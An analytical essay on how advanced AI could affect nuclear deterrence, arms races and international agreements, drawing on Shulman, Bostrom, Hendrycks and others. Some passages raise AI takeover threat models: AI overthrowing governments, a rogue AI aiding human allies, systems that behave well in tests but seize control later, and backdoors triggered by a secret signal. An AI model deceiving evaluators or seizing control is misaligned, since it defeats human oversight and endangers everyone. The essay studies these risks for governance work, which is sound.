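Fearon objected that some of the victim's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Shulman thinks enough AI could change that. Better analysis of sensor data might reveal the hidden submarines and truck-mounted missiles that retaliation depends on. He raised this while discussing what a rogue AI could do for its human allies, but a government could use the same methods. In 2024 he added that a side with much larger industry could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile and send swarms of tiny drones to find and sabotage weapons on the ground.

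Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology and security official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are more sceptical. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, which 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, they told Luisa Rodriguez that trying to dominate a nuclear power would be a massive gamble even with a 95% effective first strike.

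In an invented example, the victim has 600 warheads and a first strike destroys 95% of them, leaving 30. A missile shield that stops 95% of those would let one or two through, on average. If both figures were 99%, the chance of any getting through would be about 6%. Shulman's methods are therefore much more effective together than apart, but the attacker would have to be confident in both figures without a realistic test of either. If it was wrong by a few percentage points, it could lose several cities.

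The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite side, and the disagreement may be partly about timing. Shulman's thousands of interceptors per missile come from an industry that has already grown enormously, and a leader only twice as large as its rival can't build them. Deterrence therefore looks fairly safe early in the growth he describes, but much less safe once one side has grown for several years and the other hasn't.

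Lalwani and Winter-Levy do worry that a very fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability" before the other side has time to adapt. Such a window would strengthen the incentive to strike first. In Bostrom's account the leader gains by waiting, but if the rival will soon get better at hiding its missiles, the leader has a reason to attack before the window closes, and the rival has a reason to act before it opens.

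Even if deterrence holds, they expect AI to encourage arms races and riskier nuclear postures, and to leave governments dangerously little time to respond. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident states are that their weapons would survive a first strike, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could escalate a crisis at machine speed. By this reasoning, a leader that gets better at finding submarines may frighten its rival into automating its response, even if the leader never meant to attack.

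### Whether a wide lead makes the race safer

Shulman thinks a wide lead can make the leader more careful. A country one or two years ahead can put off building robot armies that might turn on their makers, because it has "plenty of breathing room". When the race is close, each side may build them anyway for fear that the other will. Bostrom thinks a wide lead tempts the laggard to strike.

These views are compatible, because Shulman is describing the leader's choice about its own safety and Bostrom is describing the laggard's choice about war. In Shulman's account, a lead of a year or two gives the leader room to wait, but by his 2024 estimate the same lead is enough to leave its rival with no chance in a war. Widening the lead may therefore reduce the risk of an accident while increasing the risk of an attack.

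The leader could pause and give up some of its lead. If industry doubles every three months, a leader one year ahead has sixteen times as much industry as its rival. If the leader stops growing for six months while the rival continues, the ratio falls to four. With monthly doublings, the ratio would fall from 4,096 to 64, so a leader in a very fast race could wait six months and still be far ahead.

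The laggard might not find this reassuring. Shulman notes that a country with a large robot industry could quickly use it to make weapons, so a leader that had built only civilian robots could still arm itself. A promise not to do so would run into the commitment problem again.

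## Ways to get through the shift without war

Shulman's case for an agreement starts from a danger that rival governments share. In his 2023 interview with Patel, he supposed that rushing through an intelligence explosion carried a 10% risk of AI overthrowing every government. The change might take a few months at full speed. Spreading it over one to three years would give people time to supervise the systems and check their security, and he saw competition as the only reason to go faster. Every government would benefit from the delay if it removed the risk.

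But a government might still be tempted to race if the risk of being overthrown by AI is small. To illustrate with numbers that are not Shulman's, suppose that being overthrown would be a loss of 100 for each side, that racing improves a side's position against its rival by 4, and that one racer is enough to create the whole danger. If its rival holds back, a government that also holds back gives up 4. That is worthwhile to avert a 10% risk, which is an expected loss of 10, but not a 1% risk, which is an expected loss of only 1.

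Holding back removes the danger only if the rival holds back too. If a government is 50% confident that the rival will, it can expect to save 5 by holding back, which is still more than the 4 it gives up. At 30% confidence it can expect to save only 3, so it races. The confidence it needs is

temptation ÷ (risk × loss)

| Risk from racing | Value of averting it | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
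|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 20% |
| 10% | 10 | 40% |
| 5% | 5 | 80% |
| 1% | 1 | No level is enough |

Shulman calls strong evidence of the danger "doubly beneficial" because it makes each side want restraint more and expect the other to do the same, since both can see the evidence. In the table, evidence that raises the estimated risk from 10% to 20% halves the confidence each side needs in the other's restraint, and it should also increase the confidence each side has. Patel added that nobody would suspect a government of bluffing when it says it doesn't want AI to overthrow it.

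Shulman therefore wants experiments that show how dangerous AI systems are before governments have to decide. He compares this with climate change, where decades of evidence led to a firm scientific consensus and some action, though less than he thinks was needed. The evidence about AI may be harder to interpret, because a system could behave well in tests and badly once it had a real opportunity to take control.

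Extra time would also let governments inspect each other's work and reciprocate step by step. Fearon's gunslingers can't do this because the first betrayal ends their interaction. Slower growth also reduces what a side gains by cheating before it is caught. If one side cheats for two months before the other notices, its industry quadruples if it doubles every month, but grows by only about 12% if it doubles every year, which still leaves the other side time to respond.

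Shulman's main caveat is that an agreement may fail later, once safety measures seem to be working. At a risk of 1% or 0.1%, he expects people to "round that to zero" and go ahead. A government that put its loss at 1,000, higher than in the example, would have good reason to hold back at a 1% risk, since averting it would be worth 10. It would still race if it treated that risk as zero.

People have sometimes set much stricter limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 1% risk is more than 3,000 times as high. But the calculated risk was below Compton's limit, so the United States lost nothing by keeping to it. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) point out that the episode is therefore poor evidence of whether leaders would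 give up a decisive weapon to avoid a catastrophe.

### Slowing down together

Long before the interviews, Shulman worked on this problem in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). He took up the objection that attempts to slow AI would fail because countries compete, much as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had sometimes failed, and discussed how the two cases differ.

Two years later, he and Stuart Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. Other states can tolerate one more nuclear power because deterrence still protects them. An intelligence explosion in one country would put all the others at risk, either from an accident or from the winner's dominance. But AI would be harder to monitor. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas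 AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which inspectors might have to monitor throughout a country. Other states can also punish a state that breaks a nuclear agreement, but one that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

The largest AI projects now need data centres that satellites can photograph, which makes them easier to find. But a photograph doesn't show what the chips are working on, so an agreement would still need closer checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that such checks could make countries more confident that rivals won't exploit their caution by cutting corners.

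Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses that its adversary could exploit in a war. An article in War on the Rocks applies this argument to AI. It adds that some past agreements depended on both sides accepting parity, which may be hard in a race whose winner could gain a lasting monopoly.

Shulman did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that extra time is worth much more once AI is taking over AI research, when having six months instead of two could make an enormous difference to safety. An early voluntary pause would also shrink the lead of the most cautious companies and countries, leaving them less able to slow down later.

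He thought the best outcome might be an international deal to regulate the pace during that later period. He thought a race between large blocs would be second best if the leader was far enough ahead to take its time, and a close race among companies would be worst. He was more open to a binding pause that all the great powers supported.

Getting governments to support a slowdown would be difficult because fear of fast AI is also a reason to race. A government that fears rapid AI progress will fear a rival's faster progress even more. Shulman contrasts AI with nuclear power, which countries could restrict without becoming militarily helpless. He told 80,000 Hours that a significant slowdown was possible if the great powers could limit the fear of a sudden military advantage, but he did not commit to a probability.

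Some analysts oppose any such agreement. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which argues that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for its economy and its military. On this view the temptation is much larger than 4. If racing were worth 15, a government would race even at a 10% risk, however much it trusted its rival.

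### Why knowing more can make a race riskier

Shulman's call for openness seems to conflict with a race model he helped develop, which appears in *Superintelligence*. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

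Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are to one another. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose. If no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here, more teams or more hostility raise the risk, and a larger μ lowers it because ability then matters more than cutting corners. The next table applies the model's formulas to μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

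| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because it lets a leader see when its lead is small. If every team's ability is public and *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A more cautious leader would give the second team a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. Reducing hostility helps a lot, since halving *e* lowers the risk from 42% to 23% when there are two teams and their abilities are public.

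Adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own abilities and ability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Shulman wants governments to learn how dangerous the technology is and whether their rivals are keeping to an agreement. The model by Armstrong and colleagues covers neither, because every team in it already knows the danger and there is no agreement to check. The teams learn who is ahead and then act alone. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and they suggest agreements as a way out of the race to the bottom.

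In practice it would be hard to share one kind of knowledge without the other, because inspectors who count a country's chips also learn how far ahead it is. Openness therefore seems safest as part of an agreement that already limits what each side may do. Without such limits, both sides could just learn that the race is close.

### If the leader solves the safety problem

A shared fear of losing control does not restrain a leader that has learned to control its AI. In the first example, racing is worthwhile whenever the risk falls below 4%, and the real incentive could be much stronger because the winner might dominate the world. Better safety research could therefore remove the main reason for restraint just as a decisive advantage became attainable.

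In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues for sharing the gains widely. He expects collaboration to reduce haste, leave more room for safety work and make violent conflict less likely. The gains could be so large that a small share would satisfy most of what people want, so a guaranteed share may be better than gambling on getting everything. He proposes a norm that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. As a first step, a company could promise to share with everyone any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year.

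He wants people to agree on this before anyone knows who will win. A government that thinks it has an even chance of losing has good reason to insure itself by promising to share. Once it is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from such a deal.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) offers a more practical way to give rivals a stake in each other's success. Companies would develop AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) under government rules, and investors around the world could own their shares. A country that owned part of the leading company would lose money by attacking it. The proposal includes protection against expropriation, but if the company's home government gained a decisive advantage, it could presumably change the law and seize the shares or tax away the profits. Deciding early who gets what makes agreement easier,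 but the leader still has to keep its promise after it wins.

AI itself might help with the commitment problem. In 2024 Shulman told 80,000 Hours that countries could build AI under a treaty and design it to follow the treaty's terms, even if one member ordered it to betray the others. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers a similar idea in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without this rule. A promise built into the AI this way would no longer depend on what the leader wanted later.

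The laggard would have to believe that the AI really worked this way. Shulman warns that somebody could train a system to behave normally until it received a secret signal, and that experts would find this very hard to rule out. The leader may also refuse to hand over the system for inspection, because exclusive access gives it most of its bargaining power.

Delaney suggests that a laggard could use its own weaker AI to question the leader's. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so the weaker system might catch a lie even if it couldn't have found the right answer itself. This might settle some critical questions, but it would not give the laggard full confidence in the leader's system. He also doubts that the United States would be willing to accept such tight constraints.

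### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer not to rely on promises, because they expect states to break treaties that have no force behind them. They also doubt that governments would stop voluntarily at dangerous capabilities, because their militaries want them. Their alternative is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, in which each great power expects its rivals to disable any AI project that seems to be a bid for dominance, through anything from covert interference to open attacks on data centres. They argue that this is already the default, because great powers can spy on and sabotage each other's projects fairly easily.

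This approach deals with both dangers. A rival could threaten everybody by losing control of its AI or by keeping control and using it to dominate, so other states would have reason to interfere either way. The leader doesn't have to promise to share power later if the threat of sabotage keeps it from gaining a decisive advantage. Rivals turn Bostrom's desperate strike into a standing threat, which they hope they never have to carry out or can carry out without starting a war.

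The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that the scheme relies mainly on preventive sabotage, not retaliation. A country with submarines can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it would have to detect and sabotage an AI project before the takeoff finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend being open about data centres, building them far from cities, and warning clearly how each side would escalate. They cite the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. Delaney adds that supporters of this approach might not want AI companies to adopt the strongest cyber security, since it would hide their projects from rivals. Companies worried about theft are unlikely to welcome that advice.

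Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States leading and China trying to stop it:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

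Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The individual figures are Delaney's own judgements, but the theory is demanding because every step has to hold. Even if each step were 80% likely, the combined probability would be only 51%.

Delaney lists several reasons to doubt the second and third steps. China might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying American models. No single event marks when a project becomes intolerable, so the United States could expand in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. The United States might also dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter, and that China could show where its limit lies by starting with minor attacks. Starting small would leave time to negotiate, but it would also give both sides practice at attacking each other.

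In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The race seems necessary on the assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but the same assumption makes the race dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it is finished. If they don't attack, the leader may lose control of a system that can defeat the armed forces of a great power. If the leader keeps control, the few people who command the system could undermine democracy at home.

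They call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. The 10% example is a trust dilemma, while the 1% example is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

The threat of war could turn the second case back into the first. Suppose safety research has reduced the risk of losing control to 1%, but racing also carries a 5% risk of a war in which each side would lose 100. Avoiding both risks is worth about 6, so a government will hold back if it is more than 67% confident that its rival will too. Deterrence could therefore preserve an agreement after the fear of losing control has faded, but only if a real risk of war remains.

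Trust would still depend on verification. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This may be the weakest part of their argument, since companies can use the same chips and much of the same software for research and for products. Delaney also thinks a standoff's chances of lasting for years would depend on verification, because states that can't check on each other will be under pressure to break out first.

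### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments were still far from an agreement of this kind at the end of 2026. On 9 November, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two states most likely to be leader and laggard, did not sign.

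Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said countries should agree to keep humans in control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 is a more promising place for a deal between the United States and China because both are members. China had already called for international cooperation on AI in a 2025 action plan, though the National Institute for Public Policy is wary of the regulations China proposes.

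The proposed compact mainly addresses the danger common to all governments. Disclosure and independent checks could provide some of the shared evidence that Shulman wants, and might establish inspection practices that a stricter treaty could use. But the published outline does not limit the speed of an intelligence explosion or commit the leader to sharing power or wealth with the countries it overtakes.
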